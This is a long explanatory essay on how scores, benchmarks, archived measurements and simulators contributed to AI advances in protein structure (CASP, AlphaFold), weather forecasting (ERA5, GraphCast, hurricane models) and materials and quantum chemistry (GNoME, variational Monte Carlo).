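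In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, a guide for donors who want to fund similar contests. It scored around 90 even on hard targets. Two laboratories compared the predictions with their own data and realised that they had misread the data. A third had been stuck on a structure for two years and solved it in an afternoon with the prediction's help.

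The next large gain came in 2022, when entrants adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict complexes of several proteins. By 2024 scores for single proteins had stopped rising, even though AlphaFold 3 had since come out. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limits of the measurements, and point out that bad predictions were still becoming rarer. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins for which nobody scored 90, all but three came from large targets, with 500 residues or more.

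Protein complexes were further from a solution. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard, probably because the sequences of the two carry no shared evolutionary signal across the surface where they meet. The most successful group on these combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and still did poorly on three of eight such complexes.

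For 2026 the organisers sought targets that prediction methods were likely to get wrong. They asked for antibody complexes, proteins bound to drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins that take several shapes, and proteins with few known relatives. As a rule of thumb, they said a structure that AlphaFold 3 predicts well is probably not worth setting as a target. They also asked for membrane proteins, which they considered a weak spot, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found in a sample of only 15 that methods predicted them no less accurately than other proteins.

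Choosing targets this way makes the contest more useful to developers but a poor record of progress, since a lower average score in 2026 could just mean the proteins were harder. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) describes the winning system as an ensemble that runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. This improves how people use existing predictors. A first-place ranking doesn't show how close the winning structures came to the measured ones.

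### What the contest did for the field

A blind test keeps researchers from fooling themselves. Suppose a team tries 200 equally good versions of a network on the same 100 held-out proteins, and luck gives their average scores a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 200 will look nearly 3 points better than it is, and the team will report an improvement in good faith. The advantage will disappear on proteins that weren't used to choose the winner. John Moult, who co-founded CASP and still chairs it, told Chen that the field had enthusiasms that "we would have stayed at for years" if the scores had not shown that they didn't work. Results from the 2024 round contradicted claims that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA.

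CASP is worse at identifying which ideas work, because it ranks whole entries and each entry combines many ideas. In 2024 most groups relied on some version of AlphaFold. The leaders beat the standard version by improving the alignments, trimming the sequences, and generating huge numbers of candidate structures to choose from. To separate these contributions, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest fixed, as the OpenFold team did when it retrained the network on less data.

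The organisers came close to such a test when they gave every entrant about 8,000 ready-made candidate structures for many of the targets. Some weaker groups improved, but in general the predictions were no closer to the experimental structures. A shortage of candidates was evidently not holding the best groups back.

Although the contest offers no prize money, more than 100 groups usually take part, and a good result carries great prestige. In The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, says that for nine years the laboratory organised that work around grand challenges, with "a concrete goal every project is focused on". CASP offered such a goal, along with an audience of specialists who would believe the result. This may have been its most important contribution to AlphaFold 2, though there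 is no way to test that.

Developers can also use a score to decide when to stop. Once predictions agree with experiment about as well as two experiments agree with each other, further gains in GDT_TS mean little. DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team by August 2026, and Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished the task it was built for. The Decoder's account suggests that the saturated benchmark was only part of the reason, since DeepMind also wanted staff for its Gemini language models and was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic over agents.

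Researchers who stop at a high score can miss errors that the test doesn't cover. CASP can only test predictions for proteins whose structures a laboratory has been able to measure, so AlphaFold 2 could score above 90 and still make the errors that Makhatadze later found in altered proteins.

### Donoho's common task framework

The statistician David Donoho generalised the argument for contests in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), which describes a common task framework where competitors train on the same public data and a neutral referee scores them on the same task. Renaissance Philanthropy credits the related term "common task method" to the linguist Mark Liberman and lists four elements: a task with a precise mathematical definition, a public dataset in a standard format, one or more numerical measures of success, and a continuously updated ranking.

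Donoho traces machine translation, fingerprint recognition and speech recognition on phones to decades of such work. He adds that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically.

That correlation has an obvious alternative explanation. Organisers can set up a contest only where examples exist and somebody can check the answers, and supervised training works under the same conditions. If every such field had a contest and the contests achieved nothing, the successes would still fall mostly in fields with contests. A list of successes also leaves out contests that ran for years without a breakthrough, as CASP had by 2016.

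The Vesuvius Challenge is a better case for cause and effect. People found a library of charred scrolls at Herculaneum in the 18th century and could not unroll them without destroying them. In 2023 the organisers released detailed scans and offered more than a million dollars in prizes. Three entrants then trained programs that read over 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of one scroll. The timing suggests that the contest made a difference, but the scans and prizes were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much the competition contributed beyond the data.

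Moult's testimony is useful because it describes how the scores changed research, by leading researchers to give up bad methods. Abbey Bigler, a science writer for the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, also notes that CASP inspired similar tests of protein interactions and protein function. These tests are evidence that biologists found the format valuable, but they don't show that it produces breakthroughs.

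Some supporters of contests would add to the framework the ability to generate new data on demand. Erika DeBenedictis, a physicist and synthetic biologist, wants this partly to catch methods that have been tuned too closely to the old data. Mike Frumkin, who founded Google's Accelerated Science team, considers it more valuable than a fixed dataset, because researchers may not know at first which score corresponds to anything useful. Contests can also narrow a field, because researchers who chase small gains in one number may neglect unusual ideas. People who improve the dataset may also get less recognition than those who top the ranking.

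### Why the score was not sufficient

CASP provides the strongest evidence that a good benchmark is not enough. Between about 2000 and 2010, progress on hard targets nearly stopped, although the organisers held a round every two years with much the same rules. Average scores over all targets could still rise slowly in such a period, but more because the growing PDB gave entrants more structures to copy than because methods improved.

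CASP could show entrants that their energy formulas were failing, but the alternative came from outside the scoring, when methods based on correlated mutations took off in the 2010s. Couteiral notes that some researchers attribute most of the decade's gains in predicting contacts to the growth of sequence databases. He recalls that almost nobody in structural biology used deep learning in the modern sense before 2018, years after it had transformed image recognition. The laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper, published its first real deep-learning paper in 2019.

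A contest every two years also gives entrants a reason to keep their advances to themselves. A group that finds an improvement a month after one round can publish it and help its rivals, or save it for the next round. Entrants do not have to describe their methods to CASP until after the predictions are in. DeepMind is the clearest case of secrecy. When John Jumper interviewed for a job there before 2018, its researchers would not tell him that they were working on protein structure. After DeepMind won in 2020, other researchers waited more than six months for the full method and the code.

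Commercial interests can delay disclosure further, whatever the contest's rules. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts that DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 3's trained network. Kohli told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against its sister company's work on drugs. AlQuraishi worried as early as 2018 that industrial laboratories might leave academics with little. He co-founded the OpenFold project in 2021, three years before AlphaFold 3 came out, to reproduce AlphaFold's advances openly.

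### Whether AlphaFold 2 needed a contest

DeepMind cannot have used CASP for most of its design decisions. Researchers developing a network need to know within days whether a change has helped, and CASP results come out only every two years. For everyday decisions, they need to test on measured structures held out of training. They can train on everything in the PDB up to a certain date, then test on later structures. This is weaker than a blind test because held-out answers can leak and researchers may reuse the same proteins too often, but careful researchers can reduce both problems.

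Researchers could also have tested their methods blind without waiting for CASP. Every week CAMEO, the service used to test OpenFold's networks, sends automated servers the sequences of PDB structures that are about to be released, then scores the predictions when the structures come out. LiveBench and EVA, two other automated tests, also ran weekly on newly solved structures.

In one archived week, CAMEO set 10 targets, of which it classed three as easy, six as medium and one as hard, and scored 101 predictions of single proteins. The entry Naive AlphaFoldDB averaged 87.0 out of 100 on lDDT for the seven targets it had a structure for, but 60.9 over all 10, because each missing prediction counted as zero. If that week was typical, CAMEO sets about 50 hard targets a year. CASP16 scored 54 single proteins or parts of proteins in two years, including both hard and easy ones. CAMEO therefore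 gives developers more feedback, and gives it faster, but it tests only automated servers and has no panel of experts to investigate why a method failed.

The scoring claim is therefore right that a score is needed, but its case for needing a contest is weak. AlphaFold 2 could not have been trained without a numerical measure of error, but its training program computed that measure from PDB structures and never used GDT_TS or a CASP ranking. Channing and Ghosh go too far when they treat CASP's formulation and evaluation as the critical contribution, because 130,000 pairs of sequences and structures already provide a well-defined task and several reasonable ways to score it.

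CASP may still have determined when the breakthrough happened and who made it. Without a famous contest, DeepMind might have chosen another problem, and biologists would probably have taken longer to trust a company's claim that its predictions matched their experiments.

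## Weather forecasting and the reconstructed past

Every weather forecast is a blind test, and forecasters could score their predictions reliably long before AI, so weather is more useful here as a test of the archive claim. Most AI weather models learned from ERA5, according to *Reanalysis* (2026) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that first released the dataset in 2019. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction that ECMWF produces by fitting a physical model of the atmosphere to old observations. Most of the numbers in it are not measurements, although news reports usually describe such data as decades of past weather.

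### How a physical model fills the gaps

Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites take readings at scattered places and times, but ERA5 has values for every hour since January 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart and 137 levels of altitude (Hersbach, *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, 2023). According to ECMWF, ERA5 used about 96 billion observations for the years 1979 to 2019. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on a part of ERA5 that contains about 13 trillion numbers for nearly the same period, or roughly 140 for each observation.

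The method that supplies the rest is data assimilation, which combines a forecast with new readings. Suppose a physical model forecasts 20 degrees for a town at noon, and a thermometer there reads 22. The forecast's errors have a variance (an average squared size) of 4, and the thermometer's have a variance of 1. The best estimate is the temperature x that minimises this cost function:

J(x) = (x − 20)² / (2 × 4) + (x − 22)² / (2 × 1)

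The first term measures the distance from the forecast and the second the distance from the reading. Each is divided by its error variance, so moving away from the more reliable source increases the sum more. The slope is zero at the minimum, so (x − 20)/4 + (x − 22) = 0 and x is 21.6. The estimate is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the way from the forecast to the reading. Fisher (2015), in *Introduction to Data Assimilation*, derives this rule and shows that the combined estimate has a smaller error variance than either source. Here it is 0.8, compared with 1 for the thermometer alone, so even a rather poor forecast improves the estimate from a good thermometer.

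Now suppose a second town has no thermometer, and the model forecasts 18 degrees there. The model's errors in the two towns tend to go together, with a covariance of 2. Since the forecast for the first town was 2 degrees below the reading, the method raises the estimate for the second town by 2/(4 + 1) × 2, or 0.8 degrees. The reanalysis records this estimate of 18.8 degrees for the second town.

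The full cost function has the same two parts:

J(x) = ½(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + ½(y − H(x))ᵀR⁻¹(y − H(x))

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere, a list of around 100 million numbers. The prior forecast is x_b, and y is the list of observations. B and R hold the variances and covariances of the errors in x_b and y, respectively. H converts a state into what the instruments would have measured, because a satellite measures radiation, not temperature.

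*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how ECMWF applies this method to 12-hour windows. The prior forecast comes from the previous window. H includes a run of the physical model from the start of the window to the time of each observation, so the method searches for the starting state whose later evolution best matches all the readings. ERA5 also estimates the biases of many instruments during this process. It uses the physical model from ECMWF's 2016 forecasts for the whole record.

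The data also required many human judgements. ECMWF keeps a blacklist of bad data, including readings from stuck pressure sensors, and it reran 11 periods after finding that the data showed sea ice in the Baltic in summer. Some flaws remain. Temperatures in the stratosphere jump on 1 January 2000 because ECMWF changed its assumptions about forecast errors on that date.

AI models trained on ERA5 therefore learn from physics as well as from decades of measurements. The governing equations of the atmosphere helped produce the examples these models learned from. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane expert Michael Lowry says that the models don't rely on those equations, which is true only of the trained network when it runs. The equations usually help produce the network's starting point too, because a model such as GraphCast needs a complete picture of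 the current atmosphere, and weather centres make that picture by data assimilation.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) write this as X̂(t+1) = GraphCast(X(t), X(t−1)) in the first version of their paper, *GraphCast*. For longer forecasts, the program feeds the prediction back in as the current state and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

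Each state covers the globe with about a million grid points. Every point has five surface variables, such as temperature and wind near the ground, and six atmospheric variables at each of 37 pressure levels, for a total of 227 values per point and 235 million per state. The network transfers these to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points joined by short and very long links. In each of 16 rounds, every mesh point updates its values using those of the points it is linked to, and the long links let information cross the globe in a few rounds. The network then converts the result back to the original grid as a change to add to the current state.

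DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. The engineers started with one-step forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 12 steps, or three days, so that the network learned to limit the errors that build up when it works from its own output. GraphCast only estimates what comes next at each step. It makes no choices and cannot affect the weather, so it is as clearly non-agentic as AlphaFold 2.

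*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, by Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast and the leading system of its kind. The comparison covered 69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast was significantly more accurate on 90% of them. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, which was given little weight in training. Without the two highest levels, it was more accurate on 99.7% of the remaining targets.

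Squared error favours blurred forecasts, which could have inflated GraphCast's scores. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring a town winds of 40 knots or to miss it and leave calm air. A forecast of 20 knots has a squared error of 400 either way. A forecast of 40 knots has a squared error of either 0 or 1,600, for an average of 800, even though it describes something that might really happen. GraphCast's longer forecasts do blur in this way. Lam and colleagues tested how much this mattered by blurring both systems' forecasts to minimise their errors, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the targets. Its advantage was therefore mostly real, but an average is of little use to a forecaster who needs to know how bad a storm could get. Later models address this by producing many different forecasts from the same starting conditions.

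### Scores before and after WeatherBench

ECMWF already used a detailed scorecard to compare each new version of its physical model with the last, and DeepMind based its 1,380 targets on that scorecard. Machine learning researchers also had WeatherBench, which Stephan Rasp and colleagues published in 2020. It packaged ERA5 data in a convenient form with fixed error measures and baseline scores, so a small team could compare its network with others without running a weather centre. Lam and colleagues credit such benchmarks with helping the steady progress before GraphCast.

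As with the Vesuvius Challenge, the benchmark's effect is hard to separate from that of the data, since ERA5 came out in 2019, WeatherBench in 2020, and networks that rivalled HRES in 2022. A common benchmark did make claims easier to check. After Huawei reported Pangu-Weather's accuracy on 252 targets, DeepMind could test GraphCast on the same ones, and GraphCast was more accurate on 99.2% of them. But WeatherBench uses past weather, so it isn't blind, and forecasts issued in real time are a stricter test.

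Reconstructed weather data can also leak information about the future in less obvious ways. The ERA5 state for midnight includes observations made up to nine hours later, while the HRES state includes only those made up to three hours later. Starting a network from the midnight ERA5 state would therefore give it an unfair advantage over HRES. To avoid this, Lam and colleagues started GraphCast's forecasts only at 6:00 and 18:00 UTC, when both systems use observations from up to three hours ahead.

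The ground truth is also partly a model's output. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, its assimilated estimates of the current weather, so that neither system would begin with an error. This is reasonable where observations are dense, but where they are sparse, a good score partly measures agreement with a physical model. ERA5's rainfall data has known biases, so Lam and colleagues made no claims about rain. Hurricanes allow a more independent check, because specialists compile a separate record of each storm's position and strength.

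### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Weather agencies now use AI forecasting routinely. ECMWF's own AI model went into operation in 2025, and its training begins with ERA5 (Chantry, Buontempo and Raoult, 2025, *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5*). The US National Hurricane Center started using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's to some of the model blends that guide its forecasts (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*).

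In 2025, its first season, DeepMind's model beat all other computer guidance on both the paths and the strength of Atlantic storms, according to James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). In a preliminary comparison over 13 storms, its five-day position error averaged 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physical model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). When Hurricane Melissa was still in Category 1, the weakest class, forecasters relied on DeepMind's model to predict that it would reach Category 5, which it did before striking Jamaica.

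The lead continued in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's predictions of storm paths were up to 30% more accurate than the centre's official forecasts at five days. Its predictions of storm strength only matched the official ones, and one of the centre's own blends did better than both. Part of the gap in path accuracy exists because the centre deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady while people decide whether to evacuate. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, were the most accurate available but changed much more between updates than the official ones.

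In October the centre based its forecasts for Hurricane Isaias closely on DeepMind's from the first advisory, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Physical models initially showed the storm heading towards Louisiana, but it came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, as DeepMind's model had predicted. Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and one storm is weak evidence. Franklin's figures are stronger evidence because they cover many storms, including those from a very busy Pacific season.

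Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises a *Nature* paper that tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. The model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that previously took about a decade. It can also generate 1,000 possible futures for a storm, which helps with rare dangers such as sudden strengthening.

The training data probably explain much of this success. DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a curated record of nearly 5,000 historical storms. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm paths about as well in 2025, but it underestimated their strength so badly that a simple average of past storms would have done better. A reanalysis with grid points 31 kilometres apart tends to smooth out the strongest winds at a hurricane's core. A network trained to reproduce the reanalysis will also reproduce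 this smoothing, but the storm record supplies the missing wind speeds.

That supports a specific version of the archive claim, that the network needed direct records of the quantity it was meant to predict, though it may not need many. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a simple correction to its AI model's output that reduced errors in storm strength to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The coarse fields evidently already contained much of the information. DeepMind's model also works on a 28-kilometre grid, far coarser than those of the specialised physical models it beats, and its developers cannot yet fully explain why it does so well.

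### How many years a network needs

GraphCast's 39 years of training data contain about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals, less than half the number of structures AlphaFold 2 had. Consecutive states are also very similar, so the number of distinct weather patterns is much smaller. But each state is enormous, and the same physical processes operate at a million grid points at once, so a single year of data can give a network thousands of examples of cold fronts.

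Lam and colleagues tested whether more recent data helped by training four versions of GraphCast from scratch, on data from 1979 to the end of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020. The version with the latest data forecast the weather of 2021 most accurately, but the one that ended in 2017 was still competitive with HRES. This is little evidence of how many years are enough, since every version had at least 39.

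Subich (2025), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, gives several reasons why training on recent years might help more than training on old ones. Recent weather is more like the weather used to test the network, and better observations have made the ERA5 reanalysis more accurate. Where early observations were sparse, ERA5 stays close to what the physical model would have produced alone, so a network trained on those years partly learns the model's behaviour instead of the atmosphere's. Subich also cites Couairon and colleagues (2024), who found that emphasising data from after 2000 improved their network. Old years may therefore improve a network much less than their number suggests.

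Subich's experiment used far less data. Canada's weather service wanted an AI model that would work with its own analyses, which differ systematically from ERA5, especially in stratospheric humidity. GraphCast gave poor results when it started from them. The service had upgraded its system in July 2019 and December 2021, leaving less than two and a half years of consistent analyses between the two upgrades, or about 3,500 states. Subich continued GraphCast's training on these and tested it on data from 2023. In the lower atmosphere, the adapted model beat Canada's operational physical forecast at every lead time from six hours to ten days.

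Subich used two years of Canadian data to adjust a network that had already learned from 39 years of ERA5, changing its settings only enough to suit the new data. The result shows that a short record can adapt a trained network, but not that two years are enough to learn the weather from scratch. In a control run, the same procedure with recent ERA5 data modestly improved forecasts up to three days ahead but made longer ones worse.

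Subich's paper also gives a reason to doubt that GraphCast has memorised its archive. The network has about 37 million adjustable numbers, while a single state of the atmosphere has 235 million, so the network could not store even one state at full precision. It must have learned rules that apply to many states. To find out how many years of data it needs to learn those rules, researchers would have to train the same network from scratch on, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years from the same period, as the OpenFold team did with protein structures.

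### Forecasts from observations alone

If a network could learn directly from instrument readings, the physics in ERA5 would be helpful but not necessary. Two systems test this to different degrees.

Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, produces forecasts from satellite, balloon, ship and weather station readings without a physical model. On a coarse global grid, it beat the main American physical model for several variables and lead times, and its forecasts for individual stations were useful up to ten days ahead. Its daily forecasts don't require data assimilation, but Allen and colleagues used ERA5 as the training target, so what the network learned still depends on decades of data assimilation.

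In 2024, Mihai Alexe and colleagues introduced ECMWF's GraphDOP, which they trained only on observations to predict future observations, with no reanalysis at any stage. To predict future satellite and thermometer readings, the network has to form some internal representation of the atmosphere that connects the two. It made skilful forecasts up to five days ahead, which is good evidence that a network can learn a great deal about weather from measurements alone, though it still needed a large archive of them.

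The leading systems in 2026 still train on reanalysis. Dan Brown, who leads operations at the National Hurricane Center, told AFP that the AI models were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models, The Straits Times reports. ECMWF is preparing ERA6, the successor to its ERA5 reanalysis, for 2027 and expects reanalysis to remain essential for training. Physics does not seem strictly necessary, but it seems to make the archive much more useful, probably because it turns scattered readings into complete examples in a consistent format.

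### Where the record is short

A common event appears thousands of times in 39 years of global weather, but a record-breaking one has no precedent at that place. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast predicted unusual heat, defined as the top 2% for the place and season, better than HRES at five and ten days ahead, though not at 12 hours. Heat in the top 2% still occurred many times in the training years.

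In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, a physical model, with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi. HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more. These were first-generation models, and later ones may do better, but the pattern is what one would expect of networks that have learned from a limited range of examples, whereas a physical model uses the same equations for unprecedented heat as for ordinary heat.

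In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained an AI weather model called FourCastNet after removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above from its ERA5 training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms. The model could not extrapolate from weaker storms to predict these accurately. Its general forecasts were as good as before, so an average score over the whole globe did not reveal the failure. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at predicting them there, evidently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

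Varied data is therefore as important for weather as it was for proteins, which helps to explain the forecasts of Hurricane Melissa. The storm was exceptional for Jamaica, but the historical record contains other Category 5 hurricanes.

A warmer climate shifts the whole range of weather. GraphCast receives no information about the year, greenhouse gases or ocean temperatures, so only the state of the air distinguishes a forecast for 1985 from one for 2025. This does little harm over a few years, and developers can retrain the model on recent data. But there are no observations of the climate of 2080 to train on, and nobody can check a forecast of it within days. Physical models can simulate that climate to produce training data, although a network trained on those simulations inherits the models' errors.

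## Simulators and exact checkers in place of measurements

If a physical model can produce training data for a climate that nobody has observed, a breakthrough might not need an archive of measurements. Listgarten doubts that AI can fill gaps in measurements by itself, and compares a network that trains on its own output to a perpetual motion machine. The computer vision researcher Alyosha Efros told Listgarten that a few times a year a physician with fewer than 2,000 MRI scans asks for help generating more, and that he now knows to avoid those doctors.

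### The data processing inequality

Listgarten's argument has an exact form. Let θ be the unknown fact that a researcher wants to learn (not a network's settings, as it was earlier), D the measurements, and D′ synthetic data that a program makes only from D. Then:

I(θ; D′) ≤ I(θ; D)

I(θ; D) is the mutual information between θ and D, or how much D reduces the uncertainty about θ. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a liquid is equally likely to be toxic or harmless, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. One test result provides about 0.53 bits. A program can turn that result into 1,000 synthetic results, but together they still provide at most 0.53 bits. A second, independent test raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

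Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information in D and D′ together can be added up in either order:

I(θ; D) + I(θ; D′ | D) = I(θ; D′) + I(θ; D | D′)

The second term on the left is the information D′ adds about θ once D is known. It is zero because the program used only D and random numbers. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(θ; D′) cannot exceed I(θ; D).

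If an outside source S also shapes the synthetic data, the limit rises to I(θ; D) + I(θ; S | D). S could be a physical law, a rule, or a filter that rejects wrong answers. Listgarten's example is a program that rotates known protein structures to make extra training data. The extra data helps because a person has added the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. AlphaFold 2's self-distillation also drew on an outside source, real protein sequences.

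Li and colleagues trained a model to judge chatbot replies by criteria it had to infer for itself, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements, with no outside source of feedback. It accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed.

The inequality ignores limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. Decrypting it adds no information in the formal sense, but makes the text useful to a reader who couldn't break the code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would learn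 nothing from practice games, but AlphaZero learned a great deal from them. A short set of rules and a lot of computation can therefore replace a large archive of data, provided that the rules fully describe the problem.

### Calculated energies and the dispute over GNoME

In chemistry, quantum mechanics provides rules of this kind. Density functional theory (DFT) is an approximate way to calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. It is slow, so researchers run it on many arrangements of atoms and train a network to reproduce the results quickly. Open Catalyst 2022, a catalyst dataset, contains 62,000 DFT relaxations of oxides, in which a program moves the atoms step by step towards a low-energy arrangement. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger collection from Meta, with more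 than 140 million calculations that cover 83 elements and took billions of hours of processor time.

Simulation does not completely remove the need for archived measurements. For the proteins in OMol25, Levine and colleagues cut fragments out of PDB structures and simulated their movements to get varied arrangements. Many of the dataset's inputs therefore came from measured structures, although DFT was used to calculate the labels.

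Google DeepMind's GNoME used DFT to search for new crystals. A crystal is stable if no mixture of competing substances made from the same atoms has a lower energy. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0, and a known compound AB has an energy of −1 electronvolt per atom. A candidate A₃B has the same atoms as one AB and two A's, a mixture that averages −0.5 electronvolts per atom. If DFT gives the candidate −0.6, it is stable against the mixture. At −0.4, it would tend to break down into AB and A.

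Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, first trained networks on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a database of density functional theory (DFT) results. They generated more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals and used the networks to select those likely to be stable. They then calculated the energies of the selected candidates with DFT and added the results to the training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. The project added 381,000 crystals to the list of stable ones, bringing the total to 421,000.

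The programs needed no measurements between rounds, though many of the crystals they altered came from decades of laboratory work. But the 80% is a rate of agreement with DFT, and chemists soon questioned how many of the resulting crystals were new or could be made.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, picked 10 of the crystals at random and found a known compound with essentially the same structure for each. The known structure usually had higher symmetry. In one entry from a smaller GNoME collection, terbium and samarium occupy separate, fixed positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. In a real sample they would almost certainly be mixed at random, and the compound would then have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. DFT doesn't capture this because it models crystals at absolute zero and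 leaves out entropy, which favours disorder at the temperatures chemists use to make them. Another 18,138 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and impractical for new materials.

Later work supports the criticism about disorder. In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, Song, Law and Cheng (2026) also traced GNoME's excess of low-symmetry crystals to artificial ordering. Merchant and colleagues had rechecked some of their crystals with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of those with two or three elements remained stable. That test addresses errors in the calculated energies, but it still leaves out the effect of temperature.

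GNoME had a precise score for stability, but the field has no agreed score for novelty, so whether the crystals are new depends partly on the definition. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 published GNoME entries with crystals that experimenters had recorded since 1980. Only 3.6% of the entries used a recorded combination of elements, but 76.8% had a familiar pattern of proportions, such as one atom each of three elements. The 5,000 were a curated selection and may not represent the rest. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) points out that a crystal can be new under one matching rule and known under another.

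Some of the crystals can certainly be made, since 736 of them matched structures that experimenters had produced independently. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about the rest. It describes a model that rated 347,833 of 554,054 GNoME candidates as synthesizable. However, the model cannot handle disordered compounds, which are central to the dispute. Of the four-element candidates it approved, 81% contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. Most of these candidates include two metals similar enough in size that they might mix. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) found that GNoME's entries tend to cluster in regions where crystals are harder to make.

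### Training on an equation

A network can also train directly on a physical equation, without a dataset. In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes where a molecule's electrons are likely to be. Physicists want the one with the lowest energy, called the ground state. By the variational principle, no trial wave function has an average energy below the ground state's. A lower energy is always closer to the right one, so a program can use the energy itself as the training loss.

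The hydrogen atom has one electron, and a simple trial wave function is e^(−ar), where r is the electron's distance from the nucleus and a is an adjustable number. In atomic units, its average energy is:

E(a) = a²/2 − a

Setting a to 0.8 or 1.2 gives E = −0.48. The minimum is −0.5, at a = 1, which is the exact answer. A program could find it by lowering E step by step, without using any measured energies.

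For larger molecules, a neural network replaces the simple formula. Freitas (2026), in *Introduction to the artificial neural network-based variational Monte Carlo method*, explains the procedure. The network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the value of ψ. The program draws M sets of positions, typically thousands, with probabilities proportional to |ψ|², and estimates the energy as

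E ≈ (1/M) Σ E_L(xᵢ), where E_L(x) = Hψ(x)/ψ(x)

H is the total-energy operator in the Schrödinger equation. The program then adjusts the network to lower E and draws new positions.

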